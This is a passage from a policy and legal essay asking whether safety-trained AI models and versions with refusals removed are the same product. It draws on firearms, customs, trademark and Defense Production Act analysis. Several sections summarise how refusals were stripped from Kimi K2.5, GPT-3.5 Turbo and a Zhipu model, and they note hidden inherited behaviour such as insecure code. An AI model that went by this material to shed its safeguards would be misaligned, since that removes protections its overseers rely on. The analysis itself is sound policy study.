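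A test of a helpful-only model is usually a fair guide to the released model's knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found that knowledge scores barely moved when they removed refusals from Llama models. Such a test can be a poorer guide to skill on harder tasks, since EdgeRunner's military model got 14% worse at its other work when the company removed most of its refusals. If a helpful-only model has lost ability this way, testers will underestimate how dangerous the released model is.

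A helpful-only model is a much poorer guide to the released model's values. Its developer trained it to comply with requests that the released model would decline, so its willingness to help a criminal is no evidence about the released model. Tests for deception have a similar problem, because further training can change a model's behavior on subjects the training didn't cover. Anthropic could use Mythos 5 to assess Fable 5's alignment because the two have the same weights, but that reasoning doesn't extend from a helpful-only Claude to the released one, or from the commercial Claude to Claude Gov.

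### One model for capability, two for access

Developers can seem inconsistent about whether the two versions are the same model. In its instructions for software developers, Anthropic tells customers who can't get Mythos 5 that Fable 5 "offers the same capabilities". But it also withholds Mythos from most customers because of what people could do with those capabilities. Vetting people for Mythos would be pointless if Fable offered them all.

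Both positions make sense if "capabilities" refers to the weights and the vetting concerns the service. The weights behind Fable can find a software flaw and write an attack that exploits it, but a Fable customer who asks for such an attack should get an answer from Opus 4.8 or a refusal. Anthropic can therefore test one model for danger and still have good reason to sell it as two products. The word "offers" is wrong, though, because a customer can only use the capabilities that the classifiers let through.

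This defence works less well for GPT-6 Cyber and Claude Gov. Their developers changed the training, so tests of the standard model are only indirect evidence about them. A buyer would need separate tests of the tailored version's skills and conduct.

Anthropic's use of the phrase "the same underlying model" concedes that removing Fable's classifiers leaves the model unchanged. The phrase doesn't cover a version of Claude with different training, so it doesn't show that an unrestricted Claude trained differently would be the same model. Anthropic's separate name for Claude Gov suggests that the company regards such a version as a different model.

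## Does the law treat things that are cheap to convert as the same thing?

US courts have no general rule that two things are the same if one is cheap to convert into the other. They use different tests for different purposes. A buyer or a court might still look at the cost of conversion, since developers' names are a poor guide to whether two versions are one product. A researcher removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than $500, but that low cost does not by itself show that the safety-trained model and the unrestricted variant are the same product.

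Four of these tests, from firearms, customs, antitrust and trademark law, are useful comparisons. Judges developed them in cases about products such as gun kits and corks, so applying them to AI models is only an illustration. But officials and trade groups have directly considered whether a Chinese AI model is still Chinese after a US company fine-tunes it.

### What a low price is evidence of

The argument from cost is most persuasive when the cost reflects how much has to change. The add-on file that removes refusals from Volkov's Llama model is tiny compared with the model, so the safety-trained version already contains almost all of its unrestricted variant. Both versions contain nearly everything the developer paid for in pretraining and most of what a customer would pay for.

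However, the cost of converting one version into the other can change while both versions stay the same. If a better method cut the cost of removing a model's refusals from $200 to $2, the safety-trained model and the unrestricted variant would be no more alike than before.

Converting one thing into another can also be easier in one direction than the other. Qi and colleagues needed far fewer examples to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals than developers had used to train the model to refuse. Being easy to convert is therefore different from being the same, since sameness always holds in both directions.

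Small changes can also add up. Suppose two models count as the same product whenever converting one into the other costs less than $500, and a developer makes 100 changes in a row at $400 each. Each version is the same product as the one before it, so the last must be the same product as the original. But the developer has spent $40,000 on retraining by then, and the first and last models may have quite different refusals, values and skills.

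An easy change can matter a great deal legally. For example, a signature can turn a draft contract into a binding one.

A low price of converting a model still suggests that the two versions share most of their knowledge and skill. It also shows that the refusals give little protection once a hostile person has the weights. The concern behind US firearms law is similar.

### When ease of conversion is the test

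The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines "firearm" to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile (quoted by the Independent Institute). The definition specifically includes starter guns, which fire blanks to start races. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief supporting the government's reading of the act, says the definition was part of a crackdown on manufacturers who profited from selling firearms while evading regulation.

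In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) applied the definition to kits of parts for making untraceable "ghost guns". Sellers of kits that buyers could readily turn into working guns would have to get a licence, run background checks and put serial numbers on the guns, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion discussed a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". Someone who had never seen such a kit before had made it into a gun in 21 minutes with common tools.

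The ruling is narrow. The challengers attacked the whole rule, so the government only had to show that the rule validly covered some kits. The Network for Public Health Law notes that the rule may not cover kits that require more expertise or special tools.

ATF's rule also listed factors for deciding whether something can be converted readily enough to count. Converting Kimi K2.5 would meet most of them for anyone who has downloaded its weights.

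| ATF's factor | Removing most of Kimi K2.5's refusals |
|---|---|
| Time | About ten hours of work |
| Ease and expertise | One researcher who knew how to fine-tune a model |
| Equipment | GPUs, which anyone can rent |
| Availability of parts | The weights are public |
| Expense | Less than $500 of computing |
| Scope of the change | Some further training, with the same architecture |
| Damage to the item | The model kept its core capabilities |

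A starter gun is a closer comparison than a kit, because it is a finished device and often has a blocked barrel that someone can drill out. A trained refusal similarly blocks an ability the model already has. The comparison fails for a model that never learned the dangerous material, because it has no such ability to unblock. It also fails for Claude as long as Anthropic keeps the weights, because customers can't alter them to remove the refusal.

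If lawmakers adopted this test for AI, they could regulate a safety-trained open-weight model as strictly as its unrestricted variant, but that would not make them the same product. Congress had to mention starter guns and ready conversion because a device that can't yet fire a bullet might otherwise not count as a firearm. A customer who ordered a working revolver and received a starter gun would still have received the wrong item.

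### A new name, character or use

Duties and labelling rules can depend on the country of origin of goods. When a company works on goods from another country, customs officials ask whether the work produced a new article with a different name, character or use. If it did, the country where the work took place becomes the country of origin.

The wording goes back to *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Association v. United States* (1908). A brewer cleaned, steamed and coated imported corks so that they would seal beer bottles without spoiling the beer. It then claimed a refund of the import duty, which was available only if it had manufactured something new from the corks. The Supreme Court refused because "a cork put through the claimant's process is still a cork".

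Cost can be evidence under this test. In *Uniroyal v. United States* (1982), a company attached soles in the US to shoe uppers made in Indonesia. The Court of International Trade compared the time and cost of attaching the soles with those of making the uppers, and decided that the uppers had not become a new article. Removing Kimi's refusals is estimated to cost about 1/8,000 as much as its continued pretraining. By the same reasoning, this supports the view that the unrestricted variant is the article Moonshot AI made, with a minor alteration.

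But cheap work can create a new article. In *Data General v. United States*, also from 1982, the same court held that programming a foreign memory chip in the US made it an American article, because the programming determined what the chip could be used for.

Removing refusals seems closer to attaching the soles. The unrestricted Kimi can still write code, translate and answer questions about history, and it gains little knowledge from the change. Training a base model to act as an assistant is more like programming the chip, because it gives the model a practical use. If the original refused all of a laboratory's questions about pathogens, the laboratory might reply that the unrestricted variant has a new use. Officials would then have to decide whether "use" means the model's general purpose or what one customer does with it.

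In any case, the answer would establish only where the model was made. Customs law treats a cleaned and coated cork as the same article as an untreated one, but a brewer who ordered treated corks has good reason to send back untreated ones.

### What buyers want separately

In antitrust law, a seller ties two products when it refuses to sell one without the other. The concern is that a company with power in one market will use that power to take customers from its rivals in another. Tying requires two products, so judges have to decide whether a package contains two or one.

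In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), a hospital required surgical patients to use one firm of anaesthetists. The Supreme Court held that whether surgery and anaesthesia were separate products depended on "the character of the demand for the two items", not on how they worked together. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist, so the Court treated the services as separate products even though surgery usually needs anaesthesia. The hospital still won because it lacked enough market power.

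In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court considered Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows. The court explained that whether buyers want two things separately is a rough guide to whether bundling them is efficient. If nearly everybody wants them together, selling them together probably saves money or trouble. But the test relies on what buyers wanted in the past, so it can penalise the first company to combine two things usefully. The court sent the claim back for a fuller comparison of benefits and harms, and the government later dropped it.

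For AI, the two possible products are the model and its safeguards, rather than the safety-trained model and the unrestricted variant. The case for treating classifiers as a separate product is reasonably good. Meta publishes classifiers that other companies can use with their own models, and security firms want Mythos because it lacks some of Fable's classifiers.

The tying argument is weaker for trained refusals. In *Jefferson Parish*, the Supreme Court said that competition does not suffer when a buyer has to take something he would not have bought from any seller. A government department that wanted Claude with no refusals at all would not buy refusals from anyone else, so tying law would probably not help it.

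How hard it is to separate two things matters little here. They can be two products, even if separating them is difficult, when enough people want to buy them separately. A browser that is easy to delete can still be part of a single product if nobody wants the operating system without it.

### What buyers would mind

Trademark law protects buyers from misleading names and brand owners from losing their reputation because of goods they don't control. When someone resells goods that carry a genuine brand name but differ from the ones buyers expect, US courts ask whether the differences are material. The threshold is low: a difference is material if buyers would probably care about it.

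In *Original Appalachian Artworks v. Granada Electronics* (1987), an importer sold Cabbage Patch Kids dolls that a licensed company had made in Spain. The dolls came with Spanish-language "adoption papers", and American buyers could not complete the adoption that was part of the toy's appeal. The court treated this as a material difference and ruled against the importer, even though replacing the papers would have cost very little compared with making the doll.

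A company that sold an unrestricted variant of Claude as "Claude" would have a similar problem. A school might choose Claude because it refuses some requests, so removing those refusals would matter even if both versions had the same knowledge. As with the dolls, the difference could also lie outside the product itself. Two copies of Claude with identical weights might differ materially if only one came with Anthropic's support and usage policy.

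A seller who alters a product can sometimes keep its original name by labeling the change. In *Champion Spark Plug v. Sanders* (1947), the Supreme Court let a company keep the Champion name on used spark plugs it had reconditioned, as long as it marked them as repaired or reconditioned. The Court added that some repairs might be so extensive that the original name would be wrong even with a label. People who upload altered models to Hugging Face often also keep the original model's name and add a word such as "abliterated".

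Under trademark law, therefore, the unrestricted variant seems different enough to need at least a label, while under customs law it would probably count as the same article. These answers can both be right, because trademark law concerns what buyers expect and customs law concerns where something was made.

### Is a fine-tuned Chinese model still Chinese?

In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of a model made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Perplexity had retrained it to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. The retraining was small, and the model's abilities came mostly from DeepSeek.

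Other US companies build on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model.

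The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls models modified from base models "derivatives". The term describes how Composer 2 is related to Moonshot AI's model but doesn't settle whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese. That classification can determine whether a company may use such a model in federal work, and recent laws and proposals use different wording.

The US defence budget law for 2026 bars contractors from using "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek in their defence contracts, unless they have a waiver. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, does not mention fine-tuned versions. The law firm Freshfields warns in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that it is unclear what "successor" covers.

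A contractor using R1 1776 could argue that Perplexity developed it, so it is neither DeepSeek's AI nor a successor that DeepSeek developed. The government could reply that the contractor is still using AI developed by DeepSeek, with some changes. The government's reading seems better, particularly if the US company leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, because the contractor would then be running DeepSeek's own file.

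The same law treats Qwen differently. Contractors have to stop using AI from other companies based in China only if the Secretary of Defense decides it poses a national security risk and issues guidance against it. A fine-tuned Qwen model could therefore be Chinese and still be allowed.

The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act*, a bill introduced in June 2025, would have a federal council list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The owner of a listed system could apply to have it removed by certifying that it did not come from a foreign adversary. The bill does not specify how much work a US company would have to do on a Chinese model before it could truthfully certify this.

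The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a stricter rule for its contractors in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required "American AI Systems" and banned any AI component developed by a non-US entity. Under this wording, Qwen would be banned even with its censorship removed, because Alibaba's weights would still be a component. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group, objected to the definition and wanted the clause to exclude AI that only supports a contractor's work.

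Under the same draft, if a contractor fine-tuned a model specifically for the government, the government would own the customised version and the contractor would keep the base model. GSA was therefore willing to treat the two as separate property while tracing the origin of the customised version through the base model. These positions are consistent because who owns the customised version is a different question from who built the model underneath it.

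In June GSA replaced the ban with more flexible criteria, described in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Contractors would have to maximise their use of models that US companies develop and operate. Entities under an adversary government's direction, influence or control could not develop or operate the core model. Foreign components, including open-source ones, would be acceptable if they were "incidental" and brought no security risks or foreign control.

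It would probably be hard to show that a fine-tuned Qwen model meets these criteria. Qwen supplies most of the finished model's ability, so its role is hard to call incidental. The US company could still argue that Alibaba has no control over a copy running in Virginia, and that the government should judge the system by who operates it now.

The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) objects that the revised clause has no objective standard for when a model derives from a foreign one. A company might fine-tune a Chinese model, train a smaller model on its answers, and then use the smaller model to produce training data for another. GSA had not specified at what point in this chain a model would stop counting as Chinese. The alliance warns that contractors and auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model,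 and that documentation often omits which models a model was derived from. The alliance's members sell software to the government and would benefit from looser rules, but the clause does lack such a standard.

In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party took a firmer view. Their joint report warned that companies can adapt and rename a model while it keeps "the original model's training and behavior" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers. The Trump administration was also considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials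 expected this to apply to Airbnb, so they evidently considered a customised Qwen model still Chinese.

There is some evidence that a model's original slant can survive fine-tuning. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a Ugandan chatbot built by fine-tuning Qwen to use a local language. The chatbot repeated the Chinese government's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. But its makers were adapting the model to a language, so this doesn't show how much of the slant would have survived a serious attempt to remove it.

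Even successful retraining might miss some problems. Bot Mutiny notes that the House report cites research finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that retrained such a model to discuss Tiananmen Square candidly might not fix the insecure coding, or think to test for it.

The House report also describes an alteration, costing about $4,400, that cut the refusal rate of the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is compatible with the committees' warning about inherited behaviour, because a company can cheaply change the behaviour it targets and leave the rest as it was.

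People can use the low cost of fine-tuning to argue for either answer. A critic can say that a few hundred dollars of American training hardly makes Qwen American. A supplier can reply that the censorship was the objectionable part, and that removing it was easy. Anyone who thinks an unrestricted Claude is the same product because the conversion is cheap should, to be consistent, agree with the critic about Qwen.

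The better answer depends on why the government cares about the model's origin. If it is worried about hidden behaviour from Chinese training, a fine-tuned model should count as Chinese until someone has tested it well beyond the subjects the fine-tuning covered. If it is worried about Beijing accessing federal data, where the servers are and who controls them matter much more, and fine-tuning is largely irrelevant. If it wants to avoid depending on Chinese suppliers, a downloaded copy will keep working, but the US company may still need Alibaba to make the next version.

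## Could a government demand the unrestricted version as an existing product?

Whether an unrestricted Claude is a new product became a practical legal question in February 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply one. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private companies in the interest of national defence. The government's power to demand something a company already sells is well established, but its power to demand something the company has never made is much less certain.

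### Priority, acceptance and allocation

The Act now has three parts, Titles I, III and VII. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and other powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In a 2023 order, since rescinded, President Biden used Title VII to make AI developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Rozenshtein points out that this precedent makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI. But reporting is a far lighter duty than supplying a product, and Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains the powers to compel supply.

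The most familiar of these is priority. An official gives a government order a rating, and the company has to fill it ahead of any unrated orders that would delay it. If Anthropic ran short of computing power, for example, it would have to process the department's requests before those of other customers, using the same model. Agencies use this power regularly, including to buy software. Priority alone would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the department already had Claude and objected to the terms.

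Title I also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. A company may therefore have to do business with the government even if it would rather not.

Finally, the president can allocate scarce goods, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. It has barely used the power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein draws on. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far the wording extends.

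The Congressional Research Service says that before using Title I, the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence. The statute appears to require this finding only when the government wants to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, so an order for one company to serve one department probably wouldn't need it.

The Act once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Anyone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its refusals cheaply. But without the power to seize Claude's weights, the department would need Anthropic to do the work, or would have to persuade a court that Title I covers an order to hand over a copy. Anthropic sells access to Claude rather than copies of its weights, so such an order would raise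 the same question of whether the government was asking for something the company doesn't supply.

### Can the government order something a company doesn't make?

The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Act as allowing the government to force a company to accept a contract for a product it does not ordinarily supply. Baker thinks the text doesn't go that far. If Congress had meant to give the government this power, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

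The regulation that governs rated orders gives Baker some support. A company normally has to accept such an order, but under 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c) it may reject one for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The Commerce Department can override this default, but it can't use a regulation to create a power that Congress withheld. If Baker is right about the Act, the department could not lawfully order the company to accept.

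Anthropic could also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when the government claims a vast power from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government would reply that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct the economy, so the Act plainly authorises some compulsion. It could add that an order to one company is minor compared with tariffs on most imports.

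That last point is weaker than it sounds, because even if the order is small, a court would have to accept the principle that a president may tell any capable company to make any product. Rozenshtein thinks a demand becomes harder to defend under the doctrine the further it moves from priority access to existing products, so it is important to settle how different the unrestricted version is from the existing one.

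### Claude without the two bans

In January 2026 Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare conflicted with this. Rozenshtein considered the most likely demand to be for Claude with its weights unchanged, under a contract without those bans.

The government could argue that the unrestricted version is an existing product on new terms, since deleting two clauses does not change the model. Anthropic could answer that it sells a service with a usage policy and has never sold the service without one.

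If the government used a rated order, Anthropic might not need to win that argument. The same regulation lets a company reject a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". If the bans are part of the product, the department is ordering an item Anthropic doesn't supply, and if they are only terms of sale, the department is refusing to meet them. Either way, Anthropic would have a ground for rejecting the order, unless the Commerce Department overrode it.

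The government could dispute whether the terms were regularly established, because Anthropic had already loosened much of its usage policy for the department and the terms were evidently negotiable. But Anthropic had kept the two bans in every version, and a company that relaxes some of its conditions hasn't agreed to waive the rest.

The allocation power is more promising for the government, because the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Read literally, that could include a condition that the department may use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic could reply that Congress was concerned with who gets how much of a limited supply, as with copper in the 1950s, and that the power to allocate a service doesn't include changing the rules for using it. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither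 argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation wording arguably favours the government.

He is probably right about this demand. The government would be asking for an existing model that the department already uses and that needs no further work. Anthropic's best point is that it would be providing a continuing service rather than handing over a finished tool. If a van rental firm dropped its ban on off-road driving, it would be renting out the same vans but taking on a different business risk. A court might consider that risk a reason to adjust the price or protect the company from liability, without deciding that the van had become a new product.

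### Claude without classifiers or a system prompt

The department could also ask Anthropic to switch off classifiers or remove standing instructions without changing the weights. Rozenshtein does not discuss this demand, but his analysis can be extended to it. The demand falls between new contract terms and retraining, because Anthropic would have to change the software around the model but would not have to train anything.

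The government's case would be strongest if the restrictions were in a system prompt. Business customers often write their own, so a version of Claude without Anthropic's instructions is close to something the company already sells.

When the restrictions are classifiers, the answer depends on which combinations of model and classifiers the developer supplies. For example, an order for Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards would in effect be an order for Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic could hardly deny supplying Mythos. It could object that it supplies Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, but that objection concerns the buyer or the terms, and it would be awkward to make against a department that already ran Claude on classified work.

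Mythos 5 did not exist when Hegseth made his threat. Claude Gov already had no classifiers that could block a request, so demanding the unrestricted version would have given the department little.

If no customer had bought a version with every classifier off, it would be harder to say whether that version was an existing product. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had never supplied that combination. The government could answer that a car maker that sells a model with or without a speed limiter, and with or without an alarm, can't treat a car lacking both as a new invention. The government's argument seems stronger, since the developer already makes each of these changes for some customer. Its argument would be weaker for a safeguard that Anthropic has never lifted for any customer.

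### A retrained Claude

If the department wanted Anthropic to train out Claude's own refusals, Anthropic would have to change the model's weights. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than Claude under new terms does, so Anthropic's case is stronger.

The government's textual argument relies on the Act's definition of "services", which includes work on the development of a "critical technology item". The government could describe retraining Claude as such a service, and so avoid having to show that the retrained model already exists. The definition does suggest that Congress meant to cover more than finished goods. But it does not settle whether a company must perform a service it doesn't offer, and the regulation lets companies reject orders for goods or services they don't offer.

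Claude Gov would help the government's case more than any definition would, because Anthropic had already trained it to refuse less on classified material. A government lawyer could argue that adjusting Claude's refusals for national-security customers is a service Anthropic already performs, and that the department was ordering more of it.

Anthropic would reply that it had agreed to one adjustment and refused another. Similarly, an agency that translates contracts for the army provides a translation service, but it would be a stretch to say that it already supplies translations of propaganda. The strength of the reply depends on how broadly a court describes the service, and the engineering doesn't determine which description a judge should use. "Retraining Claude for the government" covers both adjustments, while "retraining Claude to assist with mass domestic surveillance" covers only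 the one Anthropic refused.

The government might instead ask for a helpful-only model, if Anthropic had a suitable one from its internal testing. Anthropic couldn't then object that it would have to build the model. But the regulation also lets a company reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years, which describes a helpful-only model quite well. The department might not want such a model anyway, because one trained to comply with everything for testing has not necessarily been checked for the work that soldiers and analysts do.

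### What cheap fine-tuning changes

Researchers removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals using less than $500 of computing. If Anthropic could do something similar to Claude, some of its grounds for resisting an order to retrain Claude would weaken more than others.

| Anthropic's possible objection | Does cheap retraining weaken it? |
|---|---|
| It can't deliver by the date in the order | Yes. A short training run leaves time to spare, though testing could take much longer |
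| The order would cause it exceptional hardship, for which the regulations allow a company to seek relief | Yes, if the hardship is money or staff time. No, if it is lost trust among customers and employees |
| It doesn't supply the item or perform the service | No. The cost of making something is not evidence that anyone sells it |
| It makes the item only for its own use | No. The objection depends on past sales |

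The government could best use the low cost of producing the unrestricted version to show that Anthropic is "capable" of performing the contract, which is the statute's term. Anthropic clearly is capable, but capability is a condition for using the power, and it would be odd if it were the only one. Being able to make something cheaply also doesn't make it an existing product, just as a printer doesn't already sell every pamphlet it could print for the same few dollars.

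A low cost makes it easier to describe the retrained model as a minor variation. Armies often buy civilian goods with small changes, and a lorry maker that refused to paint its lorries green because it only supplied white ones would get little sympathy. But colour hardly affects what the buyer can do with the lorry or what the maker has at stake. Anthropic's refusals affect both, and they are the reason for the order. The government would have to argue that the change was too small to make a new product but also important enough to justify compelling a company to make it.

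Those positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a change can be technically small and practically important. But they show why the amount of work Anthropic would have to do is poor evidence here, because the work was never its main complaint.

The $500 figure also understates the cost of doing the job properly, because removing refusals crudely can make a model worse at its other work, as it did with EdgeRunner's military model. A department that planned to rely on the result would want careful post-training and then extensive tests, and Anthropic would need its own staff to do it. That would still be cheap compared with training Claude, but it would take more work than the research results suggest.

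### The iPhone cases

The nearest precedent for ordering a technology company to weaken its own product is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work.

In the best-known case, a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable protections on a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. This was a trivial amount of work for such a rich company, but Apple fought the order, arguing that the software would endanger its other customers if it leaked and that more such orders would follow. The FBI withdrew when someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether a small amount of labour can be an unreasonable burden.

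A magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case. He concluded that the government was asking the court to "give it authority that Congress chose ...". Apple could already get into that phone, which ran an older operating system, and had helped investigators with such phones before, but this did not persuade the judge that Apple had to help.

Rozenshtein warns against relying too heavily on these cases. The All Writs Act only fills gaps in court procedure, while the Defense Production Act gives the government a general power to compel production, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic than it had against Apple. But he also thinks courts may be reluctant to force a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its own product, even under a statute written to compel production.

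The New York ruling is a better guide to what a judge would ask than to how the judge would rule. The judge in that case asked whether Congress had granted the particular power at issue. Baker raises the same question in objecting to the broad reading of Title I, and proof that retraining is cheap would not answer it.

### Would forced retraining be compelled speech?

Under the First Amendment, the government generally can't make people express views they reject. If a developer's training choices are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, forcing Anthropic to retrain its model to stop objecting to mass surveillance would arguably make the company express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic content selection is protected expression. Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far this extends,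 and considers the question unsettled for AI training.

Anthropic could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites expressing a message she disagreed with. Like her, Anthropic would be making something to order rather than passing along someone else's words.

The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools objected that giving military recruiters the same access as other employers made them endorse a policy they opposed. The Court held that the access rule governed what the schools did, not what they said, and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'. Similarly, few people would take Claude's answer to an analyst on a classified network as a statement by Anthropic. If the analyst had asked Claude to match phone records with addresses, the answer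 might not express a view.

The objection is stronger for some kinds of retraining than others. Removing Claude's refusal to sort the records looks mostly like a change in function. Training Claude to argue that such surveillance is justified looks much more like compelled speech, because it would put a position into the model that its developer rejects. The department's stated demand was for a model it could put to any lawful use, which would have required only removing refusals.

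The government's case is also no stronger if the change would take little effort. Saluting a flag takes a few seconds, but in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) the Supreme Court held that schools could not make pupils do it. The compelled-speech argument doesn't help Anthropic much against a demand for new contract terms, though, because deleting the two bans wouldn't change what Claude expresses.

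### After the threat

Hegseth's deadline passed on 27 February, and he ordered the supply-chain designation instead. The government does not appear to have issued any order to Anthropic under the Act, so no court has had to decide whether an unrestricted Claude would be an existing product.

Bullock expected that if it had issued one, Anthropic would have complied under protest, because disobeying is a crime, and immediately asked a court for a temporary order blocking it. The government would also have had to explain why it needed to compel a supplier it was also calling a supply chain risk. But it could benefit from the Act without explaining that. Baker observes that "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" in some negotiations, and Rozenshtein suggests that the legal uncertainty may have been the point.

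The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. President Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September, as Smith (2026) reports in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law's provision on the Act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes only the expiry date, moving it to 11 December 2026. His administration has kept using the Act for other purposes, and in October it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

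On 30 November Congress was still working towards a spending deal before the 11 December deadline, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). The law firm Haynes Boone explained during the 2025 lapse that agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones while the Act is lapsed. If it lapses again, they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that were already rated. A lapse would therefore remove most of the threat to a company in Anthropic's position, at least until Congress renewed the Act.

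Congress is also considering a narrower Title I. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the law to 2031 and let the president use the priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reported that the bill had no Senate counterpart as of mid-August. Congressman Warren Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed in June adding the act to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress had not finished by the end of November.

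Under that bill, Hegseth would have had to connect his demand to a declared emergency, and a disagreement over contract terms is not obviously one. But presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, so the limit might not restrain a determined administration for long. The changes to Title I that the Congressional Research Service describes also leave Baker's question open. Even in an emergency, a court would have to decide whether the government can order a product that the company does not make.

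## What does a contract for a safety-trained model promise, and who can change the model?

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Department of War's classified work. Hegseth ordered the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk the same day. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day: "We are not providing the DoW with 'guardrails off' or non-safety trained models."

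OpenAI evidently treated safety training as something a supplier can include or leave out. But it is unclear what OpenAI has to do to keep a promise to supply a safety-trained model, because "safety trained" could refer to how OpenAI made the model, which file it supplies, how the model behaves, or the system OpenAI runs around it.

### What OpenAI's promise fixes

| What the promise could fix | How OpenAI would break it | What could change without breaking it |
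|---|---|---|
| A training process | By supplying a model that never had safety training | The refusals, if OpenAI later fine-tuned them away |
| A set of weights | By supplying any other file | The system prompt and the classifiers |
| Measured behaviour | By supplying a model that fails an agreed test | Conduct that the test doesn't cover |
| A safety system | By switching the system off | How strict the system is |

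A promise about the training process follows OpenAI's words most closely but gives the least protection. After Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, OpenAI could still truthfully have said that it had safety-trained the model. The phrase "guardrails off" is similarly weak, because it doesn't cover a model that has lost only half its guardrails.

A promise about weights would be the easiest to check, but OpenAI did not name a model or version. It has released several models since February, and a promise tied to one set of weights would lapse at the first upgrade.

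OpenAI's statement includes no refusal rates or other test results, so it does not specify exactly how the model must behave. OpenAI can also change which requests GPT-6 Astra refuses for particular accounts, so the same weights can refuse different things for different customers.

The safety system fits the rest of the statement best. OpenAI describes a cloud-only deployment with a "safety stack" that it runs itself, including classifiers it can update. Security-cleared engineers and safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the department isn't crossing the company's three red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

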